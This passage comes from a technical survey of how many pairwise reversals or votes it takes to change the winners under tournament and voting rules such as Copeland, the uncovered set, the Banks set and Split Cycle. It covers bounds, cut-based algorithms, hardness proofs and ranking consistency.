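|---|---|---|
| Copeland | m/2, rounded down | m − 2 |
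| Uncovered set, Banks set | m/2, rounded down | about log₂ m |
| Top cycle, k-kings for k ≥ 3 | m/2, rounded down | 1 |

The limit for winners is the same for all these rules because it depends only on their electing a Condorcet winner as the sole winner. If we set aside any winner x, the other m − 1 candidates beat (m − 2)/2 of one another on average, so at least one of them, y, beats at least that many. Candidate y then has at most m/2 defeats, including any defeat by x. Reversing those defeats makes y the Condorcet winner, so x no longer wins.

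Some winners do need that many reversals. Suppose x beats five others, who stand in a circle and each beat the next two. Under Copeland, x has five wins and its rivals have two each. Reversing x's win over one rival, y, makes the score 4–3. Each further reversal closes the gap by at most one, so putting y ahead takes two more, or three in all.

The same tournament reaches the limit for the Banks set. Number the circle 1 to 5 and consider the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 1, and 5 and 2. For each pair, x is the only candidate that beats both members, so x and any one pair form a chain that keeps x in the Banks set. Each candidate in the circle belongs to two pairs, and one reversal can spoil at most those two. After two reversals at least one of the five pairs is intact, so x is still in the Banks set, and also in the uncovered set, the k-kings and the top cycle, which all contain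 the Banks set.

The limits for non-winners differ much more. Reversing one comparison is always enough to bring a losing candidate x into the top cycle. If x is made to beat any member y of the uncovered set of the tournament without x, then y reaches every other candidate in at most two steps, so x reaches everyone in at most three. This also makes x a k-king for every k ≥ 3. Every loser under the top cycle or these k-king rules therefore has a margin of exactly −1, even if it lost every comparison.

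We can bring a candidate x into the Banks set by building a chain with x at its head. At each stage, the candidates who beat every member of the chain so far are keeping x out. One of them, y, beats at least half of the others in this group. We reverse y's win over x and place y directly below x in the chain. This removes y and everyone y beats from the group, leaving less than half of it. With a thousand candidates, the group shrinks from at most 999 to 499, then 249, and is empty after at most nine reversals.

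For a in example T, the group starts as the other five candidates. The strongest of them is f, which beats b, d and e. Once a beats f, only c still beats both a and f. If a then beats c as well, the chain a, c, f is complete, and a is in the Banks set and hence in the uncovered set. Brill and colleagues show that the logarithmic bound is tight up to a constant factor for both rules. To enter either set, a candidate who has lost every comparison must gain wins over a group whose members together beat everyone outside it. Erdős showed in 1963 that some tournaments have no such group smaller than a fixed multiple of log m.

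Copeland is the hardest rule for a weak candidate to win under. Any candidate can reach m − 2 wins with m − 2 reversals. This is enough to win, provided that one of the reversals is used against any candidate who beats everyone, because then nobody else has more than m − 2 wins. Fewer reversals are not enough when x has lost every comparison and y has won every one. They start m − 1 wins apart, reversing the result between them closes the gap by two, and every other reversal closes it by at most one.

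To compare margins across tournaments of different sizes, Brill and colleagues suggest dividing a candidate's margin by the largest one these limits allow. In T the maximum for a winner is 3, so f's margin of 2 in the uncovered set is two thirds of the maximum. With sixty candidates, a margin of 2 would be one fifteenth of the maximum.

When votes can move within pairs, the limits also depend on the number of voters. Extra votes for a candidate never reduce its margin under the three weighted rules, so a candidate who wins every vote in every comparison has the largest possible margin. Döring and Peters use this to derive the limits below. The Borda limit for winners holds when there are at least four candidates. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

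| Rule | Most votes needed to remove a winner | Most votes needed to bring in a non-winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | ⌊n(m − 2)/2⌋ + 1 | n(m − 2) |
| Weighted uncovered set | ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 + ⌊n(m − 2)/2⌋ | (⌊n/2⌋ + 1) log₂ m |
| Split Cycle | n + (m − 2)/2 | ⌈n/2⌉(m − 1) |

Under Borda, suppose a wins every vote and so has n(m − 1) points. Some rival b wins at least half of its votes against the other m − 2 candidates, so it is at most nm/2 points behind a. Moving all n votes between a and b closes the gap by 2n, and each further vote moved closes it by one, so putting b ahead takes about n(m − 2)/2 + 1 votes. With only three candidates, the gap is smaller than 2n, so moving votes between a and b is enough, and the margin can be as high as roughly 3n/4. A non-winner with no votes at all can share first place by taking n votes from a leader who has won every vote and n from each of m − 3 others.

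To remove a from the weighted uncovered set, b has to weighted-cover it. This requires a bare majority against a, which accounts for ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 votes, and b must then match a's vote count against each of the other candidates. If b is the strongest of a's rivals, that second step takes at most half of the n(m − 2) votes involved. For a non-winner, the halving argument for the Banks set applies with little change. In each round, the non-winner gains a bare majority against a candidate who at least ties with half of those the non-winner cannot yet reach.

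Split Cycle differs because a narrow win by b over a may not count: the rule discards it if a has strong paths back to b. Removing a from the winner set takes fewer changes if we move all n votes from a to b, so that b beats a by the largest possible majority margin, and then weaken every path back. Each such path must end with a win over b. Some candidate b loses to at most half of the m − 2 others, and taking one vote from each of their wins over b leaves every path weaker than b's win over a. To make a non-winner win, it is enough to move up to ⌈n/2⌉ votes to it in each of its comparisons, so that nobody beats it.

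With ten candidates and 1,000 voters, a Split Cycle winner can never have a margin above 1,004, while a non-winner may need as many as 4,500 votes to enter the winner set. The top cycle has the opposite imbalance, since a winner may need five reversals to leave it but a non-winner always needs just one to enter. The same margin can therefore mean different things under different rules, and for winners and non-winners under the same rule.

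### What a pairwise unit leaves out

A voter who ranks m candidates settles m(m − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons at once, so changing one ballot can alter all of them. In W, changing one ballot from a-d-b-c to b-c-d-a makes b the Borda winner. This reverses five of the voter's six pairwise preferences, while a's margin counted in pairwise votes is 2.

A weak candidate can also look closer to winning in one unit than in the other. In T, a needs three reversals to become a Copeland winner. It lost each comparison 3–0, so each reversal takes two pairwise votes, or six in total. But if two of the three voters moved a from last place to first, a would beat everyone. A count of pairs would treat those two voters' moves as ten separate changes.

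A more awkward problem is that the smallest pairwise change may not correspond to any set of rankings. In W, the only two-vote change that ends a's Borda win moves both votes from a to b in the comparison between a and b. Four of the five voters then prefer b to a. All five prefer a to d, so if their rankings are consistent, at least four must prefer b to d. But the new table still has only three voters preferring b to d, as in W, so no five rankings can produce it.

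If ballots must remain rankings, unseating a takes at least three changes of pairwise preference. Moving b to the top of a-d-b-c changes two and brings a and b level on 10 points. Swapping b and d at the bottom of c-a-d-b changes one more and gives b the win. The pairwise margin of 2 is therefore slightly too low, even as a count of pairwise preferences.

This difficulty arises only when the number of voters is fixed. By Debord's theorem, a larger electorate could produce the same majority margins as the new table. By McGarvey's construction, a reversal set for T always gives a tournament that some electorate could have produced, though that electorate may not resemble the actual voters.

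Research on bribery had already adopted this unit. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, introduced "microbribery", in which the briber pays separately for each pairwise preference that a voter changes, instead of once for the whole ballot. Each voter has a table of pairwise preferences, which may contain cycles, instead of a ranking. Brill and colleagues equate microbribery under Copeland's rule with their own weighted margin, where the weight of each change depends on the majority margins. The terms "constructive", for making a favoured candidate win, and "destructive", for stopping a disliked candidate from winning, also come from research on bribery.

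Faliszewski and colleagues defend cyclical preferences as natural when people use several criteria. Someone in a hurry might prefer a diner to fast food, and a fancy restaurant to the diner, because each extra wait is short, but still prefer fast food to the fancy restaurant because the combined wait is too long. They add that Ramon Llull, the thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher who devised a close relative of the Copeland rule, also allowed such preferences. This is a good defence where voters compare candidates in pairs, but it is of little help where the ballot asks for a ranking, because a ranking cannot express a cycle.

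They also point out that bribery can model legitimate persuasion. The same calculation can find the smallest group of voters whose change of mind would alter the result, and prices can represent how hard each voter is to persuade.

The costs in Brill and colleagues' definition can stand for the share of voters behind a result, the gap in the score of a match, or the bribe that a voter, team or referee would demand. A very high cost can represent a result that nobody could change. Russell and Walsh, for example, studied tournaments in which only certain matches can be fixed. The limits above also show how secure a rule is against match-fixing. A league that used the top cycle would be easy to corrupt, because a briber who could choose one match to fix could always put any team among the winners.

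Costs cannot fully make up for the missing ballots, however. The cost of a reversal set is the sum of the costs of its members, so it cannot reflect that a single voter may change many comparisons at once. A margin in pairwise votes is therefore a poor substitute for a margin in ballots when officials need to know how many misread ballots could have changed a result.

The margin in pairwise votes does give a lower bound on the number of ballots that must change to remove a winner. Changing one ballot alters at most m(m − 1)/2 pairwise votes, where m is the number of candidates, so removing a winner with a margin of M pairwise votes requires changing at least M divided by m(m − 1)/2 ballots. In W this gives a third of a ballot, which rounds up to one, the exact answer. With ten candidates the divisor is 45, and the bound may be far below the true number.

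## Computing a candidate's margin

In a tournament of six candidates, one can find every margin by hand after trying a few reversals. A tournament of twenty candidates has 190 pairwise results, and a winner's margin can be as high as ten. There are about 13 quadrillion ways to choose ten results to reverse, so trying them all is impractical.

Whether a faster method exists depends on the rule, whether the candidate is a winner, and sometimes whether every reversal counts equally. The table combines results from Brill and colleagues, for rules that use only who beats whom, and from Döring and Peters, for rules that use the vote counts.

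| Rule | Cost of a change | Winner | Non-winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | equal or different | polynomial | polynomial |
| Top cycle | equal | polynomial | always one reversal |
| Top cycle | different | polynomial | polynomial |
| Uncovered set | equal | polynomial | about m^(log m) steps |
| Uncovered set | different | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 3-kings | equal | polynomial | always one reversal |
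| 3-kings | different | polynomial | NP-hard |
| k-kings, k ≥ 4 | equal | NP-hard | always one reversal |
| k-kings, k ≥ 4 | different | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Banks set | equal or different | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda | one per vote | polynomial | polynomial |
| Weighted uncovered set | one per vote | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Split Cycle | one per vote | polynomial | NP-complete |

In every case marked "polynomial", the algorithm finds both a cheapest set of changes and its cost. The Copeland entries also follow from earlier work on microbribery by Faliszewski and colleagues.

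### Copeland winners

A Copeland winner x stops winning only if some rival y ends up with more wins than x. For a given y, only reversing x's wins or y's defeats helps, because no other reversal lowers x's score or raises y's. If x leads y by g wins, the gap must change by g + 1. Each useful reversal changes it by one, or by two if it reverses a win by x over y.

The algorithm therefore compares two plans for each rival y. The first keeps the result between x and y and reverses the g + 1 other useful results whose reversals have the lowest weights. The second reverses x's win over y, then as many of the lowest-weight others as are still needed. Suppose x leads y by two wins, reversing the result between them has weight 5, and every other reversal has weight 1. The first plan then makes three reversals with a total weight of 3, while the second makes two with a total weight of 6.

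If all reversals count equally and several candidates share first place, each of them has a margin of 1, because reversing any of its wins leaves another ahead.

### Cutting a winner off from a rival

To remove a winner x from the top cycle, we have to pick a rival y and break every chain of wins from x to y. If we could delete results, this would be the minimum cut problem: finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no path from x to y. By a theorem that Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, that total weight equals the largest flow the network can carry from x to y when each link's capacity equals its weight. Standard algorithms find both the cut and the flow in polynomial time. If every link has weight 1, the largest flow is the largest number of paths from x to y that share no link.

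A pairwise result can only be reversed, not deleted, and a reversal might open a new route to y. For the top cycle, reversing a minimum cut does not open one. Let S contain x and every candidate x can still reach after the deletion. The minimum cut consists of the wins by members of S over candidates outside S. Once those are reversed, everyone outside S beats everyone inside it, so x cannot reach y.

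The uncovered set and the k-kings limit the length of the chains. A candidate x stops being a k-king if some candidate y is more than k steps away, so a cut only has to block chains of at most k steps.

For the uncovered set, where k is two, the calculation is simple. The only possible routes are the direct one and those through a single third candidate, and no two of these routes share a result. The cheapest cut therefore takes the direct result, if x beats y, and the cheaper of the two results on each two-step route. These are the numbers for f in example T when every reversal costs 1:

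| From f to | Routes of at most two steps | Cut for the uncovered set | Cut for the 3-kings and top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | direct, through b, through d, through e | 4 | 4 |
| b | direct, through d | 2 | 3 |
| c | through d, through e | 2 | 2 |
| d | direct, through e | 2 | 2 |
| e | direct, through b | 2 | 2 |

The smallest number in each of the last two columns is 2, so f's margin is 2 under all three rules. Longer routes matter only for b, which f can also reach through e and then c. The same method gives c a margin of 1 in the uncovered set. Its only route to d of at most two steps goes through f, so reversing either c's win over f or f's win over d removes c from the set.

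Routes of three steps can share results, but a minimum cut is still easy to find. A three-step route from x to y starts with a win by x, ends with a loss by y, and has a result between two other candidates in the middle, so each result can appear in only one position. We can therefore draw a network in which every result appears once and no path contains more than three results. An ordinary minimum cut in that network gives the answer. Mahjoub and McCormick (2010), in *Max Flow and Min Cut with bounded-length paths*, showed that ordinary flow methods solve the problem for limits of up to three steps.

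### Why a minimum cut can be reversed

Brill and colleagues prove that reversing any minimum cut has the same effect as deleting it, whatever the limit k on path length. This is obvious only when there is no limit. They also show that no set of results that removes x when reversed can be smaller than a minimum cut. For some y, such a set must contain a result from every path of length at most k from x to y, since any path it missed would survive the reversal.

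To see why reversal is safe, suppose that a minimum cut contains u's win over v, and that reversing this result opens a new path of at most k steps. The new path runs from x to v, then to u, and then to y. Every result in a minimum cut is necessary, so the original tournament had a path of at most k steps that contained u's win over v and no other result in the cut. That path ran from x to u, then to v, and then to y.

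We now swap the endings of the two paths. One combined route follows the new path from x to v, then the old path from v to y. The other follows the old path from x to u, then the new path from u to y. Both routes avoid the cut, so each must have more than k steps, for a total of more than 2k. But the original paths had at most 2k steps in total, and the swap removed the step between u and v from each, so the combined routes have at most 2k − 2. This is a contradiction, so the new path cannot exist. If the new path uses several reversed results, the same counting works with more pieces.

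The proof fails when a cut contains an unnecessary result. In T, take f's win over e, b's win over e, d's win over c, and e's win over d. Deleting these four results leaves f with no route to c. But if we reverse them instead, f still beats d, d now beats e, and e still beats c. Candidate f reaches everyone within three steps, so it remains a 3-king.

The problem is that e's win over d is redundant. The other three results already cut f off from c, and reversing only those three does remove f. Brill and colleagues give a counterexample of the same shape. Their proof works for any cut from which no result can be dropped, so an algorithm that finds a cut larger than the minimum can discard the redundant results and safely reverse the rest.

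### Paths of four steps or more

The network for three-step routes does not extend to four-step routes. On a four-step route, a result between two candidates other than x and y can be the second or third step. The network would need two copies of that result, and a cut might count one reversal twice.

No other method is likely to avoid this problem, because computing the margin of a k-king is NP-hard for every fixed k of four or more. The margin can be computed in polynomial time when k is two or three, or when there is no limit on the number of steps.

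The proof starts from vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem. Given a drawing of points with lines joining some of them, the problem is to find the fewest points that together touch every line. Brill and colleagues turn the drawing into a tournament with two special candidates, x and y. Each point becomes a group of candidates with short routes from x to y running through it. The two ways to block a group's routes with few reversals are to reverse one result in the middle or to reverse two outer ones.

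Reversing a point's middle result takes fewer reversals than reversing its outer results, but every line in the drawing adds routes that use the outer results of both its endpoints and avoid the middle ones, so at least one endpoint of each line must have its outer results reversed. If the drawing has p points and its smallest cover has c of them, blocking all the short routes takes p + c reversals, two for each point in the cover and one for each of the others. Subtracting p from x's margin therefore gives the size of the smallest cover.

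The construction adapts one for general networks in *Length-Bounded Cuts and Flows*, by Baier, Erlebach and colleagues. A tournament needs a result for every pair, so the construction adds the missing results, most of which point backwards, away from y. Because x stops winning if it can no longer reach any one candidate, not just y, Brill and colleagues also add large blocks of candidates so that cutting x off from anyone other than y takes many more changed results.

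Baier and colleagues also prove that finding a cut within a factor of 1.1377 of the minimum is NP-hard in general networks once the limit reaches four steps. For tournaments, Brill and colleagues prove only that the exact margin is hard to compute.

A rougher approximation is easy when all reversals have equal weight. We pick any path of at most k steps from x to y, add all its results to the cut, delete them, and repeat until no such path is left. The chosen paths share no results, and every cut must contain at least one result from each, so this cut is at most k times as large as the minimum. After dropping any redundant results, we can reverse the rest. Doing this for every y and keeping the smallest set gives the margin to within a factor of k.

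For small tournaments, we can compute the margin exactly. Twelve candidates have 66 pairwise results, and a winner's margin is at most six. We can test every set of up to five reversals, about 9.7 million in total, and if none of them stops the candidate from winning, the margin is six.

There is also a formula that is usually exact for large random tournaments. A winner x certainly drops out if all its wins are reversed, or if some other candidate y has all its defeats reversed and becomes a Condorcet winner. The margin is therefore at most

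min(wins of x, fewest defeats of any other candidate).

Brill and colleagues prove that when a fair coin decides each pair, this upper bound is the true margin of every candidate at once, with a probability that tends to one as m grows. The result covers the top cycle and the k-kings for k of four or more. Such a tournament has so many routes between x and y that cutting only a few edges can separate them only right next to x or right next to y.

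The formula happens to be exact for every top-cycle winner in T. Candidate f has a margin of 2 because f has four wins and each of c, d and e has two defeats. Every other winner has a margin of 1 because f has a single defeat. But the formula can be badly wrong. Brill and colleagues construct tournaments in which the top-cycle margins include every number from 1 up to any chosen limit, while the formula gives all candidates the same value.

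### The Banks set

Checking whether a candidate wins is easy under the other rules here, but Woeginger proved in 2003 that it is NP-complete for the Banks set. Brill and colleagues show that already knowing a candidate is a winner does not make its margin easier to compute.

The reduction starts with any tournament and any candidate x in it, and adds two candidates, y and z. Candidate y loses to x but beats everyone who beats x, so nobody can be added above x in the chain formed by x and y. This makes x a Banks winner in the enlarged tournament. If we reverse x's win over y, x stays in the Banks set only if it was there in the original tournament. The results of z ensure that no other single reversal can remove x if it was an original Banks winner. The margin of x is therefore 1 if x was not in the original Banks set and at least 2 if it was, so computing it would answer Woeginger's question.

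A similar construction handles non-winners. Here x loses to y and z, and z beats everyone in the original tournament. Candidate z can be placed above any chain headed by x, so x is not a Banks winner. Only y beats z, and the one reversal that might help is to let x beat y, so that y can join the chain and block z. This reversal makes x a Banks winner exactly when x was one in the original tournament.

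In both cases it is hard to tell a margin of 1 from a margin of 2, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of less than two.

### Why non-winners are often harder

To remove a candidate from the uncovered set, it is enough to break all its short routes to one rival, so an algorithm can solve a separate cut problem for each rival. Adding a candidate requires opening short routes to every rival it doesn't yet reach. A single reversal may open routes to several of these rivals, and different reversals can help overlapping groups. Finding the smallest sufficient set of reversals is therefore a covering problem, a type of problem that tends to be hard.

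Copeland avoids this difficulty because it compares total wins. For a non-winner x to become a winner, it must still be true that no rival finishes with more wins than x. But each pairwise result gives one win to exactly one candidate, so a single flow problem can include the conditions for all rivals.

Each comparison gives one point to one of its two candidates. Giving the point to the candidate who won the comparison has zero cost, and giving it to the loser has the cost of reversing the result. We fix a final score s, require x to receive exactly s points, and allow every other candidate at most s. Standard minimum-cost flow algorithms then find the lowest-cost way to assign whole points. We repeat this for each possible winning score, from the average of (m − 1)/2 up to m − 1, and the lowest cost we find is the margin.

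Candidate b in T shows why it helps to consider all the results together. Suppose again that each reversal is weighted by the number of votes it takes. Reversing f's win over b takes 2 votes and leaves five candidates tied on three wins. Reversing both d's win over b and f's win over d produces the same tie and also takes 2 votes, one for each reversal. If reversing f's win over b took 5 votes, the two reversals involving d would be the better choice.

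For the top cycle, finding the smallest change that makes a losing candidate win is a shortest-path problem. The candidates in any tournament can be divided into groups whose members can all reach one another through chains of wins. These groups can be ordered so that everyone in a higher group beats everyone in a lower one, and the top cycle is the highest group. To join it, a losing candidate x needs a chain of wins leading to one of its members, which requires reversing some results.

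The algorithm finds the shortest path from x's group to the top group. The length of a step from a lower group to a higher one is the fewest votes needed for a member of the lower group to upset a member of the higher one. The first step can also use an upset by a candidate in a group below x's, since x already reaches those candidates. The length of the shortest path is the size of x's margin. Two upsets by way of a middle group may take fewer votes in total than one upset against the top group. In T there are only two groups, a and the other five candidates, and every upset by a takes two votes, so a's margin measured in votes is −2.

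### Small dominating sets and the uncovered set

When all reversals count equally, getting a candidate x into the uncovered set with the fewest reversals is equivalent to finding a small dominating set, a group of candidates such that everyone outside the group loses to at least one member. Candidate x is uncovered exactly when the candidates it beats form a dominating set among the candidates other than x, so the problem is to find the fewest wins x must gain for this to be true.

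We can ignore reversals that do not involve x. Suppose we make y beat z so that x can reach z through y. This reversal helps x reach only z, and making x beat z directly would also let x reach z with one reversal.

Because x never needs to gain more than about log₂ m wins, as shown earlier, an algorithm can try every group of wins up to that size. With fifty candidates, five wins are always enough, and there are about 2.1 million groups of at most five. With a thousand, nine are enough, but there are more than 2 × 10²¹ groups of nine. The number of steps is of order m raised to a power proportional to log m, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function.

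To show that a much faster algorithm is unlikely, Brill and colleagues reduce the problem of finding the size of a tournament's smallest dominating set to that of computing a margin. They add a candidate x who loses to everyone in the tournament. The number of wins x needs to enter the uncovered set equals the size of the smallest dominating set in the original tournament. They note that Yang and Guo used a similar reduction in 2017.

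Megiddo and Vishkin's *On finding a minimum dominating set in a tournament* (1988) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding that dominating set would also give a polynomial-time test of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of M clauses containing C log² M variables, for any constant C. The obvious method of trying every assignment takes about M^(C log M) steps.

Computing the margin of an uncovered-set non-winner is also unlikely to be NP-complete. If it were, as *New Results on Directed Edge Dominating Set* (2019) explains, every problem in NP would have an algorithm almost as fast as the one for this problem. That would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that some problems in NP take exponential time. The problem therefore seems to belong to a small class between P and the NP-complete problems.

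Computing a small margin by trying every group of k candidates takes about m^k steps, which can be slow in very large tournaments. *Interval number for tournaments in P3-convexity* (Capozzoli, Couto and Junchaya, 2026) sets out a general result that rules out an algorithm in which k does not appear in the exponent of m. If finding a dominating set of size k in a tournament reduces to another problem whose parameter is at most proportional to k, the exponent of m in any algorithm for that problem must grow at least in proportion to k, unless the exponential time hypothesis is false.

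Brill and colleagues' reduction keeps k unchanged, so the result applies to the margin. Trying every group is therefore close to the best possible method. Capozzoli and colleagues use the same argument to place a different tournament problem between P and the NP-complete problems. Nobody appears to have published a faster algorithm for candidates' margins in 2025 or 2026.

### How different costs make the problem NP-hard

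Searching through small groups works because beating some small group of rivals is always enough. If reversals have different weights, however, the reversals needed to beat that group may weigh too much. The plan with the lowest total weight may then use many low-weight reversals, and the logarithmic limit on their number no longer applies.

Brill and colleagues use this to encode set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. They create one candidate for each set and one for each element, and let each set's candidate beat the candidates for the elements in that set. Candidate x loses to all of these candidates but beats another candidate, y, who beats all the sets' candidates and loses to the elements' candidates.

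Candidate x can already reach every set's candidate in two steps, through y, but cannot reach the elements' candidates within two steps. Reversing x's defeat by a set's candidate has weight 1, and every other reversal has a prohibitively large weight. To enter the uncovered set, x must beat enough of the sets' candidates to reach every element's candidate through them, so its margin is minus the size of the smallest set cover.

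Replacing y with a longer chain extends the proof to k-kings. The chain's length is chosen so that x can reach every set in k steps but needs k + 1 steps to reach the elements. The only reversals within the budget create shortcuts from x to individual sets, and each shortcut brings that set's elements within k steps of x.

### Rules that use the vote counts

Borda is a version of Copeland in which every pairwise comparison distributes n votes instead of one win. The algorithm for a winner a goes through each rival b in turn. It first moves votes from a to b in their own comparison, where each vote moved narrows the gap between their scores by two. If that is not enough, it takes votes from a or gives votes to b in other comparisons, in any order, because every changed vote counts equally toward the margin.

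For non-winners, Döring and Peters use a minimum-cost flow in which each comparison sends out n units. A vote has weight 0 if it stays with its current candidate and 1 if it moves. The algorithm again tries every possible winning score. For d in example W, three of the four votes can come from a and one from b, which leaves a and d on eight points each and the other two candidates on seven.

A winner a drops out of the weighted uncovered set when some rival y beats a and wins at least as many votes as a against everyone else. Each of these requirements concerns a different comparison, so we can find the cheapest way to satisfy each one separately and add up the costs. If w(y, z) stands for the votes that y wins against z, the total for a given y is

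max(0, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − w(y, a)) + the sum of max(0, w(a, z) − w(y, z)) over all other candidates z.

In W, the total is 3 for b, 4 for c and 5 for d, so a's margin is 3.

Making a non-winner win is NP-complete, again by a reduction from set cover. Döring and Peters choose the vote counts so that a non-winner x is one vote short of an advantage over the elements of each set. One extra vote against a set's candidate gives x a path to every element in that set. Any change that would let x reach an element without using a set that contains it takes as many votes as there are elements, so it never takes fewer votes than a cover.

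With only one voter, the weighted uncovered set is the same as the ordinary one, and the search through small groups still works. With more voters, some changes can require altering only one vote while others require altering very many. Giving changes different weights has the same effect on the ordinary uncovered set.

Computing a Split Cycle winner's margin again uses minimum cuts. A winner, a, loses if some rival y beats it by a majority margin greater than the strength of every path from a back to y. The algorithm tries each rival y and each possible target t for y's majority margin over a. It shifts enough votes between a and y to reach the target, then finds the smallest further change that brings every path from a to y below strength t.

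Moving one vote changes a majority margin by two. Reducing a win's majority margin from μ to below t therefore requires moving (μ − t)/2 + 1 votes, and a minimum cut with these numbers as capacities gives the total. Döring and Peters state the capacities in units of majority margin, so theirs are twice as large.

In Holliday and Pacuit's example, a beats b by 1,000 votes, but b wins the election because the path from b through c to a is stronger, at 2,000. Moving 501 votes from b to a raises a's majority margin over b to 2,002, so b no longer wins. Moving 501 votes from b to c also works, because it lowers the path's strength to 998. Any mixture of the two also takes 501 votes. Making c beat b would take 1,001, so b's margin of victory is 501.

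For Split Cycle non-winners, Döring and Peters start from the dominating set problem for arbitrary networks, in which the goal is to choose as few points as possible so that every point is either chosen or next to a chosen one. They create two candidates for every point, and the non-winner x loses narrowly to one of each pair. One vote in the right place strengthens a path from x through the other candidate for a chosen point, enough to cancel x's defeats corresponding to that point and its neighbours. The smallest number of votes that makes x a winner therefore equals the size of the smallest dominating set.

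Unlike tournaments, arbitrary networks do not always have small dominating sets, so no quick search is available. *New Results on Directed Edge Dominating Set* also reports that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest dominating set of an arbitrary network to within a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size. Because the reduction exactly preserves the size of the smallest dominating set, the same limit applies to the margins of Split Cycle non-winners.

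## Whether margins rank the candidates well

Sorting candidates by margin gives a ranking, from the most secure winner to the loser furthest from winning. For the uncovered set in example T, f comes first, then c, d and e tied, then b, then a. Such a ranking is useful only if it has few ties and is consistent with clear evidence that one candidate is better than another.

Winning more comparisons should at least not hurt a candidate. A rule is monotonic if a winner remains a winner when one of its defeats becomes a win. Brill and colleagues prove that under a monotonic rule, turning a defeat into a win never lowers a candidate's margin. Copeland, the top cycle, the uncovered set, the k-kings and the Banks set are all monotonic. Döring and Peters prove the same for Borda, the weighted uncovered set and Split Cycle.

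### When one candidate covers another

A candidate x covers y if x beats y and everyone y beats, which makes it hard to argue that y is the better candidate. Brill and colleagues call margins cover-consistent if x's margin is at least as high as y's whenever x covers y.

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee this. The proof also needs a property that Brill and colleagues call transfer-monotonicity. Suppose that x is a winner, y beats z, and z beats x. Reversing both results transfers z from the candidates y beats to those x beats. Under transfer-monotonicity, x must still win.

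Together, the two properties imply cover-consistency. Suppose x covers y and neither wins. We take the smallest set of reversals that makes y a winner and adapt it for x by swapping the roles of x and y. If the original set gives y a win over a candidate who beats both of them, the adapted set gives that win to x instead. If it gives y a win over a candidate x already beats, the adapted set keeps that reversal, so that x and y both beat that candidate. But if the original set also reverses x's win over that candidate, the adapted set needs neither reversal. The adapted set is therefore no larger than the original.

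To show that the adapted set makes x a winner, we start from the tournament in which y wins and strengthen y further. If x originally beat a candidate that y did not, and the set changed neither result, we reverse both, so that y beats that candidate and x loses to it. We also let y beat x. By the two properties, y still wins. The resulting tournament is the one the adapted set produces, with x and y swapped. The rules do not depend on candidates' names, so x must win in the adapted version. In T, for example, b covers a. Wins over d and f bring a into the uncovered set, and the same two wins would bring b in, although b needs only one reversal.

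If x and y both win, the same exchange turns a set that removes x into a set that removes y and is no larger. It also shows that y cannot win while x loses.

Transfer-monotonicity is easy to check for the rules that use only who beats whom:

- Under Copeland, x gains a win, y loses one, and nobody else's score changes.
- Under the rules based on paths, the only result that x could have used and lost is y's win over z. Since x now beats z directly, any path that used that result becomes shorter.
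- Under the Banks set, z cannot have been in the chain headed by x, because z beat x. The chain is therefore intact, and z cannot be placed above it because z now loses to x.

Brill and colleagues construct an artificial rule to show what can go wrong without the second property. With four or more candidates, the rule excludes anyone who loses to a candidate with exactly one win. It is monotonic, because an excluded candidate who loses another comparison is still excluded. In their example, seven candidates each beat three of the others, and an eighth, x, loses to all seven. Nobody has exactly one win, so everybody is elected. If x instead beats one of the seven, x has exactly one win and that candidate is excluded, so each of the seven has a margin of 1. Excluding x takes more reversals, because one of the seven would have to lose all its wins except the one over x. So x has the highest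 margin despite losing every comparison.

Cover-consistency has to allow ties in the margin. Suppose x beats y and z, and y beats z. Then y covers z, but reversing x's win over either one brings that candidate into the winner set under all these rules, so both have a margin of −1.

The proof does not cover the Slater rule, which elects the top candidate in the ranking that contradicts the fewest results, because that rule fails transfer-monotonicity. Brill and colleagues leave open whether its margins are cover-consistent. Every Slater winner has a margin of 1, so the margins are of little use for ranking winners.

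Even a Slater winner x who beats everyone can lose that status after one reversal. Suppose the other candidates need r reversals to form a consistent ranking, and y is at the top of one such ranking. After reversing x's win over y, the ranking with y first, x second and then the others in the same order contradicts only r results. Any ranking with x first contradicts at least r + 1, so x is no longer a Slater winner.

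### Why Split Cycle needs its own proof

For rules that use vote counts, Döring and Peters define a transfer as taking one vote from y's count against z and adding one to x's count against z. Borda and the weighted uncovered set satisfy this version of transfer-monotonicity, but Split Cycle does not.

In the counterexample with ten voters, d beats a by a majority margin of 6. Candidate a is still a winner because the path from a through b and c to d is just as strong, which cancels the defeat. The weakest win on that path is b's win over c, also by 6. If b loses one vote against c and a gains one against c, b's margin over c falls from 6 to 4, and a's rises from 2 to 4. The path through b and c and the path through c alone now both have strength 4, which is too weak to cancel the defeat by d. Candidate a is therefore no longer a winner, even though it gained a vote.

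Döring and Peters nevertheless prove directly that Split Cycle's margins are cover-consistent. If x weighted-covers y, anyone who beats x also beats y by at least as much. Any path from y back to that opponent gives a path from x that is at least as strong, because x does at least as well as y against the next candidate on it. So if the opponent's defeat of x counts, its defeat of y counts too. This remains true after we exchange the roles of x and y in a set of vote changes, so bringing x into the winner set never takes more votes than bringing y in, and removing x never takes fewer than removing y.

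### Margins and the number of wins

A more demanding test compares margins with Copeland scores, which count each candidate's wins. Margins are degree-consistent if a candidate with more wins never has a lower margin, and equal-degree-consistent if candidates with equally many wins always have equal margins. Margins with both properties are strongly degree-consistent. For rules that use vote counts, Döring and Peters compare margins with Borda scores instead.

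| Rule | Degree-consistent | Equal-degree-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | yes | yes |
| Copeland | yes | no |
| Uncovered set, k-kings, Banks set | no | no |
| Borda, weighted uncovered set, Split Cycle | no | no |

In the table, k is a fixed number of at least three. The result for the top cycle follows from an identity about the minimum cuts used earlier to compute margins. If cut(x, y) is the size of the minimum cut from x to y, then

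cut(x, y) − cut(y, x) = wins of x − wins of y.

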